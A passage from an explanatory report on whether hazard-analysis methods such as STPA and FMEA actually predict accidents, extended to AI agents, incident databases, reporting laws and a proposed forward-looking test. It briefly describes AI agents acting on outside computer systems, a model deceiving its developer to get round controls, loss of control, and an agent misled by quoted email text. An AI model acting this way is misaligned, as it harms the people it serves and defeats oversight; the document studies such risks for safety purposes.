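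A trial of forty projects would be too small to show a difference in serious accidents, but it could compare what the teams find and what their companies change as a result. Independent engineers could judge the findings without knowing which method produced them. The teams would still know which method they were using, and a team that has just learned an exciting new one may work harder. Giving the HAZOP teams equally enthusiastic instructors would reduce this difference in effort but not remove it.

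### Checking the analysis itself

Few researchers try to validate their work, which is unsurprising given these obstacles. Sadeghi and Goerlandt (2021), in *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis*, examined 151 articles published in *Safety Science* between 2010 and 2019. They found no differences in how often researchers attempted validation across industries, countries, types of model or stages in a system's life. With 151 articles divided among many industries, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the result gives no reason to think that one industry, such as nuclear power, validates more often and could be an example to the others.

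Sadeghi's doctoral thesis, *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), concludes that validation is uncommon among researchers and that practitioners find it hard because they have no clear guidance. Older and more numerical methods have a similar problem. *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) notes that several industries rely on calculated accident risks in design and licensing, while academics have done much less research on whether the calculations are valid.

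Sadeghi proposes a framework of 15 tests for checking each step of an STPA, based on ideas about validation in related fields. Reviewers would use the tests to judge how comprehensive, accurate and credible the analysis is. A reviewer using them on the Park controller might ask whether the losses include damage to other people's property, whether the control structure leaves out the repair shop, and whether every unsafe control action leads to a listed hazard.

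Such checks don't need any incidents, so it doesn't matter that accidents are rare and reports are selective. Reviewers can also run them before anyone builds the system, when mistakes are cheap to correct. The checks could also give regulators such as the NRC the criteria they lacked for judging an STPA. But a reviewer can only notice what she knows or can work out. If neither she nor the analysts think of wheels locking on ice, the analysis will pass every check and still miss that accident.

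*Reasonableness of a proposed System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) validation framework* (Sadeghi and Goerlandt, 2023) reports interviews with STPA experts about the framework. The experts liked the clear guidance for each step and thought some of the tests derived from theory were worth considering in practice. This is evidence of face validity, but it comes from people who already believe in STPA. A harder trial would be to secretly remove some loss scenarios from good analyses and count how many of the gaps reviewers find with and without the framework's 15 tests. Sadeghi says the framework needs more testing to confirm that it is useful in practice.

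The engineering organisation SAE has since published *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), which defines the terms, the steps and the documents that analysts should deliver. Its scope includes demonstrating that a company has carried out an "effective" STPA. Following the standard can show that the analysts did all the steps, but it does not by itself show that they found the right hazards, which an effective analysis must also do.

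*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that has a language model write an STPA and then checks the result. The program goes through all four types of unsafe control action for every command, so no type can be missing, but the language model supplies the content. An engineer still has to find out whether each entry is true.

Some researchers combine expert review with incident records. In *Using occurrence data to map the elements of a risk model*, MacKinnon and colleagues (2022) adapted a model from aviation to the risk of ship collisions in crowded waters. They mapped real incidents onto it to confirm that it could describe them consistently, then asked outside experts how suitable its safety barriers seemed. They concluded that the model was useful in shipping but that particular uses needed further examination. This conclusion is fair because neither step could have shown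 that the model was false, since a model with enough categories can describe any collision and experts can agree on a barrier that doesn't work.

### Studying safety work instead of accidents

Rae and colleagues think the whole field has gone wrong, including their own work. They borrow their standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. For a research programme to progress, he argued, each new theory should predict something its predecessors did not, and at least some of those predictions should turn out to be true. He called a programme degenerating if it only adjusts its assumptions to explain away wrong predictions.

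They acknowledge that STAMP made novel predictions when it appeared in 2004, and that industry then adopted it widely enough to supply plenty of data for testing them. But researchers mostly wrote more applications, and by 2020 the theory had barely changed. No one had found a case in which STAMP and FRAM, another systems-based approach, make different, testable predictions.

The lack of any test comparing STAMP with its rivals is a more serious problem than the lack of change, because without such a test a company has no evidence for preferring one over another. A theory that stays the same for 16 years may be right, and Thomas has since revised the procedure for finding loss scenarios.

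Rae and colleagues describe how a typical method comes to look successful. A researcher invents it, and colleagues use it in hindsight to show how it could have prevented a famous accident. Companies then try it without measuring anything and call the result a success. Eventually somebody reviews the literature and declares that the method works because many people have used it. The handbook's references to presentations at MIT's own workshops fit this description closely, but the blind tests at the nuclear and fertiliser plants do not.

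Rae and colleagues propose an alternative with seven commitments, the first of which is to study work rather than accidents. Researchers should watch what people do instead of relying on surveys or written procedures, and should describe current practice before proposing changes to it. They should also treat practitioners as partners. When researchers apply their own method to an example they have chosen, they should call it a "worked example", not a "case study". In a real case study, the work would have happened without the researchers, who try not to influence it.

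For STPA, this might mean sitting in on the analyses at a car company for a year. The researchers would note who raises each scenario, which ones the group drops and why, and what the people who control the budget do with the recommendations. They could learn things that incident records can't show. The analysts might find most of their scenarios in conversations with the software engineers and only write them into the tables afterwards. If so, the company could perhaps skip the tables. Or the recommendations might be excellent but not carried out, as happened with the reboiler at the Williams plant.

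Observation of this kind can show how people use a method and whether it changes designs, but not whether the changed designs hurt fewer people. Rae and colleagues concede that researchers probably can't evaluate that directly. Researchers also can't easily blind such a study, and the few companies that let them in may not resemble those that don't.

Rae and colleagues also go too far when they call accidents the least useful thing for safety researchers to study, of little use beyond the first stages of building a theory. Showing that a method prevents accidents takes thousands of years without one, but a single accident can show that an analysis was incomplete, as long as the facts are clear and the list of hazards existed beforehand. The missing valve function at the fertiliser plant showed that the HAZOP there was incomplete, and watching the HAZOP team at work would not have shown it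 as decisively. The choice between studying accidents and studying ordinary work is an old one. In a paper on accident investigation, Dien describes specialists who implicitly reject the analysis of events and would rather study daily routine. He asks whether the problem is analysing events at all, or how industries analyse them and act on the results.

Companies could begin with the evidence they already have, since, as Rae and colleagues point out, no organisation needs permission to collect data about its own activities. A carmaker with 50 finished STPAs could trace every recommendation this year, record which ones changed a design, and search its warranty claims and crash reports for the hazards it decided not to fix. Those hazards are the best test it has, because the analysts wrote them down before anything happened and nobody fixed them.

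## What evidence is there that hazard analysis works for AI systems?

Researchers, including some at leading AI companies, have shown that people can carry out STPA and FMEA on AI systems, but they have found out very little about whether the hazards they list go on to happen. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that the safety frameworks of leading AI developers mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but describe no systematic method for finding hazards. An AI company would need finished hazard analyses before it could check them against later events, as the carmaker could.

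### Three assumptions that AI systems strain

Suppose a clinic puts an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, in charge of its reception desk. The agent reads patients' emails, books and cancels appointments, and can run commands on the clinic's computer. Each step of STPA is harder to apply to this agent than to the Park controller.

The Park controller's specification stays the same until an engineer changes it. The clinic can forbid its agent to cancel urgent appointments, but nobody can write a rule for every email a patient might send, and the agent's behaviour may change when the developer releases a new version of the model. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed practitioners who asked how STPA or FMEA could work for a system with no defined application, or with many, such as a large language model. People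 may also disagree about the losses. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) points out that engineers have traditionally used STPA where everyone agrees what is unsafe, such as an aircraft crash, while people often disagree about which effects of an AI system are harmful.

STPA also needs a list of commands. "Shift to Park" is one command, and an analyst can go through the four ways it could be unsafe in an afternoon. For the clinic's agent, "run a command on the computer" is a single arrow in the control structure, but it covers printing a map, deleting the patient list and emailing the list to a stranger. An analyst who treats all this as one command will write entries too vague to use, but she will never finish if she splits it up. Software doesn't solve this, because even the program in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* goes through only the commands that appear in the control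 structure.

Finally, an analyst looks for loss scenarios by examining the controller's decision rule and process model. Anyone with access to the Park software can read its rule. A language model has no such rule, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. One research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that the functions of a large model are spread through it without clear boundaries, which makes them very hard to assess. This problem varies a lot between AI systems. A doctor can see how much weight a simple linear model gives to each measurement, but can't do the same with a model that generates images.

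Supporters of STPA can fairly reply that analysts have always had to deal with human controllers, whose behaviour nobody can fully specify. Green and colleagues analysed automated parking without a specification of the driver's brain. STPA also requires no failure rates, which nobody has for a newly released model. The analyst can write "the agent cancels an urgent appointment" without knowing how likely that is or what inside the model would cause it, and then require a receptionist to approve cancellations. Mylius similarly argues that analysts can apply STPA to the system around a model, including its filters, monitors and human supervisors, even while the model's internals remain a research problem.

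The reply shows that an analyst can do an STPA of an AI system, but not that she will think of the right scenarios. An analyst who lists drivers' mistakes has probably driven a car, and can draw on a century of crashes. She has much less experience with language models, which can make mistakes that no person would. Copies of the same model can also make the same mistake at once. Human receptionists at 1,000 clinics will make different mistakes on different days, but if all the clinics use the same model, one oddly worded email from a health insurer could mislead every agent on the same morning.

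*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) considers a more extreme case, in which people cannot control a very advanced AI at all. Nobody could then build an effective control structure for it. An analyst could still describe the resulting accident in STAMP's terms, as inadequate control, but could not recommend a workable constraint.

### What the early studies counted as success

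In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) studied how effective STPA is for systems that use machine learning. From an initial 144 papers, they kept the 31 that applied STPA to such a system, 11 of them about automated road vehicles. All 31 produced safety requirements, four also produced test cases, and another four produced new system designs. The table that lists these outputs does not record whether any predicted hazard occurred. Qi and colleagues write that STPA appears effective for these complex systems because it is holistic and systematic, but this is a reason to expect good results rather than evidence of them. In 17 of the papers, researchers had also modified STPA or combined it with another method, so even measured success in those papers would not necessarily have shown that standard STPA works.

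The survey's most useful finding is that only two of the 31 papers modelled how people develop the machine-learning component, while the rest covered only its operation. This omission is serious because a failure may be caused by the data or the training. For example, an automatic braking system might fail to recognise a pedestrian in snow because nobody collected pictures of snow. An analyst who starts with the finished car could easily stop at "the camera system did not detect the pedestrian".

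Qi and colleagues propose a version of STPA called DeepSTPA, which adds the stages of development to the control structure and breaks the AI model down into its layers. They compared it with another team's STPA of an emergency braking system by looking at how much more of the system the DeepSTPA diagram showed. They reason that including more control actions in the diagram may help analysts identify more unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. That is probably true, but identifying more scenarios does not necessarily mean foreseeing more accidents.

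*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, by Rismani and colleagues, reports first impressions of FMEA and STPA from interviews with 30 people whose jobs at six companies involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer took about five minutes to explain each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten minutes. The practitioners liked the structure that both methods offered, and several appreciated that STPA begins with the people affected and what they could lose. But they thought it would be hard to draw a control structure for a machine-learning model, and the interviews ended before they could say much about loss scenarios.

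This is evidence of face validity, from practitioners with no expertise in safety engineering. They wanted better evidence, and were interested in exploring STPA only if someone could show them concretely how it worked and what it delivered. The findings are also mixed. According to Rismani and colleagues, Martelaro and colleagues had earlier interviewed eight participants and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning.

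Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other software, and use by artists. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who developed or evaluated such models. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage. For the data stage, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. Both lists included a foreign-word filter that also removes new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA identified problems between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements to another too late.

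The researchers then checked whether each list included anything that could lead to social or ethical risks, and anything that nobody had reported in the literature or the media. Each list included both. However, the unreported entries can't be evidence of criterion validity, because they can't match a recorded incident. The entries that match known problems, such as filters that let adult images through, are weak evidence of foresight because researchers in this field would almost certainly have heard of them. Rismani and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and note that none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The lead author also used both methods on the same material, so the second analysis may have benefited from the first.

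In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon studied a wider range of systems, including one that predicts sepsis in premature babies, one that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and one that generates images for film storyboards. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. The team documented its own experience of using STPA and concluded that the method's main concepts and steps apply to AI but need adapting. Each project had experts who could correct the team's misunderstandings, which makes the conclusion more credible than one from a desk exercise. However, the team judged STPA by its experience of using it, and analysts can find a method illuminating even when it leads them to miss the cause of the next accident.

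### How Mylius judged STPA for frontier AI

Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical AI agent doing research inside an AI company. Korbak and colleagues had already published a sketch of a safety case for the same situation. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Mylius tested whether STPA would reveal causes that the sketch had left out, and it did. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss.

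The comparison is not very demanding because, as Mylius acknowledges, Korbak and colleagues never meant their sketch to be exhaustive. A second person might also have added to it in an afternoon without using any method. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes, since other systematic methods might have led to similar ones. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* cites Mylius's work as a demonstration that STPA finds causes that unstructured methods may miss, and uses this as part of its case for basing a framework on STPA. This is technically the same claim, but the paper leaves out that the unstructured analysis was only a sketch.

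Mylius recommends that AI companies run a pilot study of STPA and judge it by the new loss scenarios it finds, how severe the resulting losses would be, and how much staff time it takes. This would help a company decide whether it can spare the staff time for STPA. The company could learn whether the new scenarios are realistic only by testing them or waiting to see if they occur.

The closest evidence in this work to a test against real incidents comes from outside AI. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They reportedly found defects behind at least four major incidents that an earlier analysis would likely have prevented. Preventing incidents is a more relevant measure than novelty, and the pilot took little staff time. But someone had to judge in hindsight what an analysis would have prevented.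 The result also may not carry over to a language model, because it lacks the kind of decision rule that engineers can read in ordinary software.

### STPA carried out by language models

Several groups now have language models do part of the STPA analysis, which greatly reduces the work involved. In principle, this also makes STPA easier to test, because a researcher can repeat an analysis 50 times. So far, the researchers have mostly measured things other than how well STPA works.

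*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that its software was highly accurate when tested on STPA models that engineers and researchers had already built. Accuracy here means agreement with the original analysts, so the software could score well while missing the same things they overlooked. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that language models were effective at working through a checklist of six ways a command can be unsafe, based on one running example.

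*Who Analyses the Analyser?* compared five language models by giving them the same descriptions of an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183, a fourfold difference that came from the models. When the researchers repeated the analyses with four of the models, the number of actions listed was fairly stable, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 12% or less in 11 of 12 cases. But a stable number doesn't show that a model listed the same actions each time.

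Software, like people, has difficulty checking whether two lists contain the same entries. An early version of the tool compared labels, and reported total disagreement between models that used different names for the same controller. The next version counted shared words. On most kinds of entry, it missed 43 to 61 percentage points of the agreement found by a program that matches sentences by meaning. The same two analyses could therefore look mostly different or mostly alike, depending on the software.

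The paper also applies STPA to the tool itself, which is an AI system. The researchers first used STPA to derive eight rules for such tools, for example that they must log every request to the language model. They then ran the tool on a description of its own design and searched the results for keywords connected with the rules. Two strong models working together covered all eight rules, while a weaker pair covered three. Because the rules came from an STPA, this tests whether language models can repeat one. The strong models would not have scored lower for missing a danger that the original analysis had also missed.

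The keyword scores are also hard to interpret. Over three runs, the weaker pair covered an average of 4.7 of the eight rules without any instructions and 3.0 with the full set. An earlier, less controlled run had suggested the opposite, but the researchers report that it did not replicate. As a check, they had a language model judge the texts, and it agreed only weakly with the keyword search (kappa 0.39). *Who Analyses the Analyser?* also includes 20 requests designed to tempt the tool into bad behaviour, such as inventing a safety standard. Adding 21 rules of conduct raised the tool's average score on these requests from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, a large improvement. However, an analysis can avoid all these faults and still identify few of the problems that later occur.

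*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) says it is still an open question whether STAMP is as useful for AI as for other systems, and that an analysis is valid only within the boundary the analysts draw. The more detailed the analysis is within that boundary, the more likely people are to mistake a system that has passed it for a safe one. A manager who receives a list of 183 unsafe control actions may well be more reassured than one who receives a list of 45, though neither number shows that the system is safe.

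### What the AI incident records contain

Public databases of AI incidents can be used to test these analyses. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe the best known, the AI Incident Database, which they help run. In 2024 it held more than 750 incidents, supported by over 3,000 third-party reports. It covers alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part, so an automated car that runs a red light without hitting anyone can count. A second database, AIAAIC, also includes controversies. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), both take their material mainly from news and trade media.

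The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches news reports for AI incidents, and has published a common framework for reporting them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. A near miss could therefore appear in the AI Incident Database but not in the OECD's monitor, and a researcher who compared the same STPA hazard analysis with both would get two different coverage figures. The paper adds that AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses.

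Journalists describe who got hurt and which company was responsible, but they rarely have access to the software. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators need logs of what the system did, details of how it was built, and information about the tools it could use, none of which the public databases collect. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares the columns of the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. It finds that only six are compatible and that neither database has enough detail to identify causes. Some crashes of automated cars have separate entries with no distinguishing technical details. The Uber crash is an exception because it had a public investigation.

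It is harder to establish how often the cause is missing. By 2024, editors had classified about a quarter of the incidents by technical cause (188 of about 750), but that share reflects the editors' progress, not how many incidents have a known cause. The classification labels known and possible causes separately because the editors often had to infer what had gone wrong from incomplete reports.

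Missing causes can make a coverage figure almost meaningless. Suppose a researcher has 100 records and can identify the cause in only 30. The analysts had listed 18 of those 30 causes, so coverage seems to be 60%. For the other 70 incidents, they may have listed none of the causes or all of them. If *k* is the share of records with a known cause and *c* is the coverage among those records, true coverage lies between:

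kc and kc + (1 − k)

With k = 0.3 and c = 0.6, that is anywhere from 18% to 88%. The researcher could assume that the 30 known cases are typical, but they probably aren't, because investigators look hardest at deaths. She could also ignore the causes and match only the outcomes, but almost any list would score well under such a loose rule.

Incidents involving AI are also hard to count. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues ask whether this was one incident or one for each family, and they can't say exactly when it began or ended. The same question arises when a popular language model gives thousands of people the same wrong answer. How such incidents are counted could determine the coverage figure, as with the organ outlines in Erlangen.

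Companies have better information, but they don't detect every incident automatically. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### What the law requires companies to report

Legal reporting duties could eventually produce better records, because governments can ask for information that journalists can't get. Sidhu and colleagues describe the reporting deadlines in the European Union's AI Act and in SB 53, a California law on frontier AI (the most capable general models).

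| Law | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

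Short reporting deadlines help authorities limit the damage, but a company will rarely understand the cause of a complicated incident within two days. A report written that quickly would be of little use for testing a hazard analysis unless a full investigation followed.

Both laws also focus on harm that has already happened. SB 53 covers loss of control of a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Its one clear exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. This counts even if nobody is hurt. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. If an agent got into another company's computers and injured nobody, the incident would not fall under the loss-of-control clause, though it might be the kind of event that an STPA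 should have foreseen.

The reports go to public authorities, so researchers can use them only if the authorities share them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* argues that mandatory reporting would also let regulators require rigorous and comparable methods of finding causes. This would make the records much more useful, but it would also build one accident model into every report, as in the Swedish nuclear industry.

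### Could the 2026 agent incidents serve as a test?

In 2026, agents belonging to AI laboratories acted on real computer systems outside the laboratories. Anthropic disclosed such incidents in July, and OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published reports in August. These incidents are useful test cases because the developers hold logs and system details that news reports lack. But developers have little incentive to publish everything they find, so an outside organisation's account is valuable even when it covers the same events.

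Mylius's paper (September 2025) and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025) can be fairly compared with the incidents of summer 2026, because neither could have been adjusted to fit them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* is from 2026, and a scorer would have to check whether it came out before the incidents.

Mylius's analysis would be hard to score because it is so narrow. It focuses on one loss, the theft of a company's intellectual property, and covers only the period after the company has deployed the agent. An incident that began during testing, or that harmed somebody else's systems, would be outside its scope. The hospital researchers excluded incidents outside the scope of their FMEAs, but a scorer who did the same with Mylius's analysis might have none left to count. Counting those incidents as misses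 would also be unfair, because Mylius developed loss scenarios for only four unsafe control actions, chose them to illustrate the method, and did not claim they were the most important.

The December paper has the opposite problem, because a perfect score would be easy to get. It sets out general types of causes based on STPA, and leaves open whether they cover every way of losing control of an AI. A type such as missing feedback will fit almost any incident in which an agent did something its supervisors had not noticed. STAMP's categories are similarly broad, so coders can always sort an accident into them.

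A scorer could make the comparison stricter by requiring a match on the command, the context and the reason, which the best entry in the nuclear blind test seems to have provided. But both papers may lack entries that specific for the systems involved. There are also too few incidents for a precise result. If four proved suitable and an analysis covered all four, the Wilson 95% confidence interval for its coverage would still run from 51% to 100%.

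The incidents may be more useful for finding gaps than for calculating a score. Qi and colleagues found that 29 of the 31 papers they examined modelled only the system's operation. An incident that began while a laboratory was training or testing a model would expose this weakness. An analyst could then check whether her own control structure includes the people who set up the tests, the computers that run them and those computers' connections to the outside world.

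## How could a hazard analysis for an AI system be tested fairly?

The incidents of summer 2026 happened before anyone had agreed how to score hazard analyses against them. In a fair test, the scoring rules would be set first, and the test would begin before the AI system goes into use, so that analysts can't fit their lists of hazards to what happened. Nuclear researchers have run a test with much of this design, but it studied control-room crews instead of software.

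### Predicting the mistakes of control-room crews

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely people are to fail at a task, such as shutting the right valve in an emergency. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes a large test of HRA methods at a simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions about particular actions, and 14 crews of licensed operators attempted those actions in two simulated emergencies. In one, a steam generator tube burst, and in the other, the steam generators lost their water supply. Each emergency had a basic version and a harder one in which important instruments had failed.

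In the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study, the crews did not know which emergencies to expect. The staff who analysed the crews' performance did not know the predictions, and the group that compared the predictions with the performance assessed the predictions before seeing any results. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* says that the study differed from earlier ones mainly in comparing methods with data instead of with each other. Most studies of STPA and FMEA still compare one method's list of findings with the other's.

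Many teams underestimated how often crews would fail at the hardest actions. One gave a 2.5% chance of failure for an action at which every crew failed. If that figure were right, the chance of even three failures in a row would be 1 in 64,000. Another team gave a 2% chance that a crew would fail to find and isolate the leaking steam generator in the harder version, but half the crews failed. The crews had to keep reassessing the plant as the emergency developed, whereas both teams had assumed that crews following an emergency procedure no longer needed to work out what was wrong.

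According to the NRC, analysts also made the opposite mistake of being too pessimistic. Seven of ten crews did not start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry, but all seven started it before the reactor core was damaged. Most analysts had expected a crew that failed once to be more likely to fail again, and one team of analysts put the chance of a second failure at 31%. The evidence against that estimate is not conclusive, because if each crew had a 31% chance of failing, all seven would still succeed about 7% of the time.

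No method was consistently the best, and none was consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Even excluding the highest and lowest prediction for each action, the predicted probabilities typically differed by a factor of ten in one emergency and up to a hundred in the other. In some methods, analysts described how a crew might go wrong. These descriptions often matched what crews did, but the analysts who wrote them did not necessarily give more accurate probabilities. This is mildly encouraging for STPA, which produces descriptions but no probabilities.

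Fourteen crews were too few to check small probabilities. If nobody fails in 14 attempts, the 90% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.01% to 13%, so predictions of one failure in 1,000 and one in ten would both fit the result. The researchers therefore also used recordings and interviews to rank the actions by difficulty, and checked whether each team had predicted the same order.

The test had three weaknesses that a test for AI could avoid. The first was that, with one exception, only one team used each method, so a poor score could be due to the team. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up at an American plant in which two teams used each of four methods. Most teams ranked the actions by difficulty almost correctly, though many again underestimated the difficulty of the hardest one, at which all four crews failed.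 Two teams using the same method usually gave probabilities within a factor of ten of each other, and much of the difference came from the analysts' decisions about how to apply the method.

The second weakness is that the organisers told the teams which failures to consider. Julius, Moieni and colleagues (2014) explain in *Next Generation Human Reliability Analysis* that the Halden study tested how well analysts estimated the chance of a failure, but not whether they would have identified it themselves. Identifying the failure is the main difficulty in a hazard analysis for AI, so the teams would have to start without a list of failures.

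The third is a conflict of interest. An NRC summary describes the experts who made the comparison as independent, but Julius and colleagues report that EPRI belonged to that group and also submitted predictions. They also report that EPRI's predictions matched the overall size and trend of the results well. This may be true, but Julius and colleagues work for a company that helps develop EPRI's methods.

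### A forward-looking test, step by step

Suppose a company is about to equip 200 clinics with the reception agent described earlier. Researchers recruit 30 teams with similar experience and randomly assign ten to STPA, ten to FMEA and ten to a plain brainstorm, in which people write down whatever they think could go wrong. The brainstorm provides the baseline that the hospital studies lacked.

All the teams get the same documents and the same number of hours. They send questions to the developers in writing, and every team sees every answer. If the STPA teams need two days of training, the brainstorm teams should spend two days learning how the agent works. Otherwise the STPA teams might do better only because they spent longer thinking about the problem.

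Each team ranks the entries in its list before handing it in. The researchers later calculate coverage for the whole list and for its top 50 entries, so a team can't win by writing more. An outside organisation stores the lists before the agent goes into use and publishes a hash of each file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single word.

The researchers also publish the rules for what counts as an incident and as a match. Suppose the agent cancels an urgent appointment because a patient's email includes an old message asking to cancel a different appointment. The hazard analysis entry "agent cancels an urgent appointment" matches only the command. A full match would also include the context (the patient still needs the appointment) and the reason (the agent treats quoted text as a new request). Reporting partial and full matches separately would show how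 much a team's score depends on vague entries.

Once the agent is in use, people who have not seen the lists collect incidents from sources the analysts don't control, such as patients' complaints, the clinics' appointment records and a random sample of the agent's sessions. They describe each incident in a standard form and group incidents with the same cause.

Two coders then match incidents to entries separately, without knowing which method produced which entry. An editer who takes no part in the matching should first rewrite all the entries in the same plain style, because a phrase such as "provides the command when" would identify an STPA entry even with the teams' names removed. The researchers could also mix in a list written for a different system, such as a hotel's booking agent. If the coders match 15% of the clinics' incidents to that list, they are being too generous or the entries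 are too vague, and the other scores are probably inflated too.

The company will fix some of the hazards during the test, and it would be wrong to withhold an entry that could save a patient's life. When the company adds a safeguard, the researchers should count each time it prevents harm as an incident. Otherwise the results would leave out the best entries.

### How many incidents does the test need?

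To estimate coverage to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the researchers need approximately this many independent incidents:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here *p* is the coverage they expect. For coverage near 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.24 ÷ 0.01, or 92.2, which rounds up to 93. A margin of 5 points would require 369.

These incidents have to be independent. If each flaw in the agent causes five incidents, and a list covers either all five or none, the researchers need 465 incidents from 93 different flaws. The repeated mistakes with organ outlines caused this problem in Erlangen.

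Comparing two lists requires a different calculation, because incidents that both lists cover or both miss don't show which is better. Suppose only the STPA list covers 25% of the incidents, and only the brainstorm list covers another 10%. STPA's share of the incidents covered by just one list is then 25 ÷ 35, or 71%. If the lists were equally good, we would expect 50%. About 41 such incidents would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Incidents covered by just one list make up 35% of the total, so the researchers need about 117 incidents in all.

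If only one team uses each method, adding more incidents won't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the team. Suppose coverage varies between teams using the same method with a standard deviation of 12 points. With one team per method, a difference of 30 points could easily be due to differences between the teams. With ten teams per method, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points, provided they had enough incidents to measure each team's coverage well.

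### How many hazards did everyone miss?

A coverage figure doesn't include hazards that have not yet caused an incident, and some of those may be on nobody's list. The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed, as it did for the warfarin clinics. Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and check what share of the next catch is marked.

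Suppose one team lists 60 hazards and another lists 70, with 25 in common. If the two teams found hazards independently, the estimate is:

total = 60 × 70 ÷ 25 = 168

The two lists together contain 60 + 70 − 25 = 105 different hazards, so about 63 are missing from both. Even if the assumptions hold, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 130 to 200.

The assumption of independence is usually wrong. People who have read the same news stories or taken the same course tend to think of the same hazards. Suppose that ten of the 25 shared entries are on both lists only because both teams had read about the same incidents. Independent teams with lists of the same lengths would have shared 15, and the estimate would be 60 × 70 ÷ 15 = 280. A shared background therefore makes the estimated total too low, and the lists seem more complete than they are.

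Language models make this problem worse. Two runs of the same model might each list 60 hazards and share 50, which gives an estimated total of only 72. The researchers would conclude that the model had found almost all the hazards, when the second run had mostly repeated the first.

Other errors make the total too high. If one team looks mainly for broken parts and the other mainly for bad feedback, they will share few entries even if both have done well. Hazards that could not happen have the same effect, because two teams rarely invent the same one. Engineers should therefore remove these entries before anyone calculates the total.

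### When the model changes during the test

AI developers often replace a model within months. If the clinics have ten independent incidents a month and the agent gets a new model every four months, collecting 93 incidents takes more than nine months and spans three models. An analyst could reasonably object that she wrote her list for the first model.

The researchers should record the model, its tools and its permissions with every list and every incident. They can then report coverage for the original version separately from coverage for all versions. If coverage is 60% before an update and 40% after it, the original analysis may have been good but no longer fits the system. This would help the company decide how often to pay for a new analysis.

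The department in Erlangen found a practical way to keep its analysis up to date. When a report matched no failure mode on the list, a safety officer trained in FMEA worked backwards from the incident to the failures that could have contributed to it. The officer suggested ratings for each new failure mode based on the worst that could happen, even if the incident itself had been harmless. People from several professions met to review the ratings, and the new failure mode then appeared as a button on the reporting screens. The 42 unmatched reports led to the 16 additions to the original list.

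One of the additions involved a deep-learning model that the department used for research. The model could mark damaged but noncancerous tissue as a tumour, for example by mistaking bleeding for a metastasis. The original team had not listed this error, and staff now had a reason to check each tumour the model marked.

Kornek and colleagues found that reports were less useful for measuring how often something went wrong. Sometimes two people reported the same incident, or one report covered several earlier ones. Because staff probably left many incidents unreported, the department used reports to raise a failure mode's likelihood rating but never to lower it. Kornek and colleagues suggest searching the hospital's databases automatically instead, for example to count how often staff finished the organ outlines on time. An AI company could search its agent's logs in a similar way.

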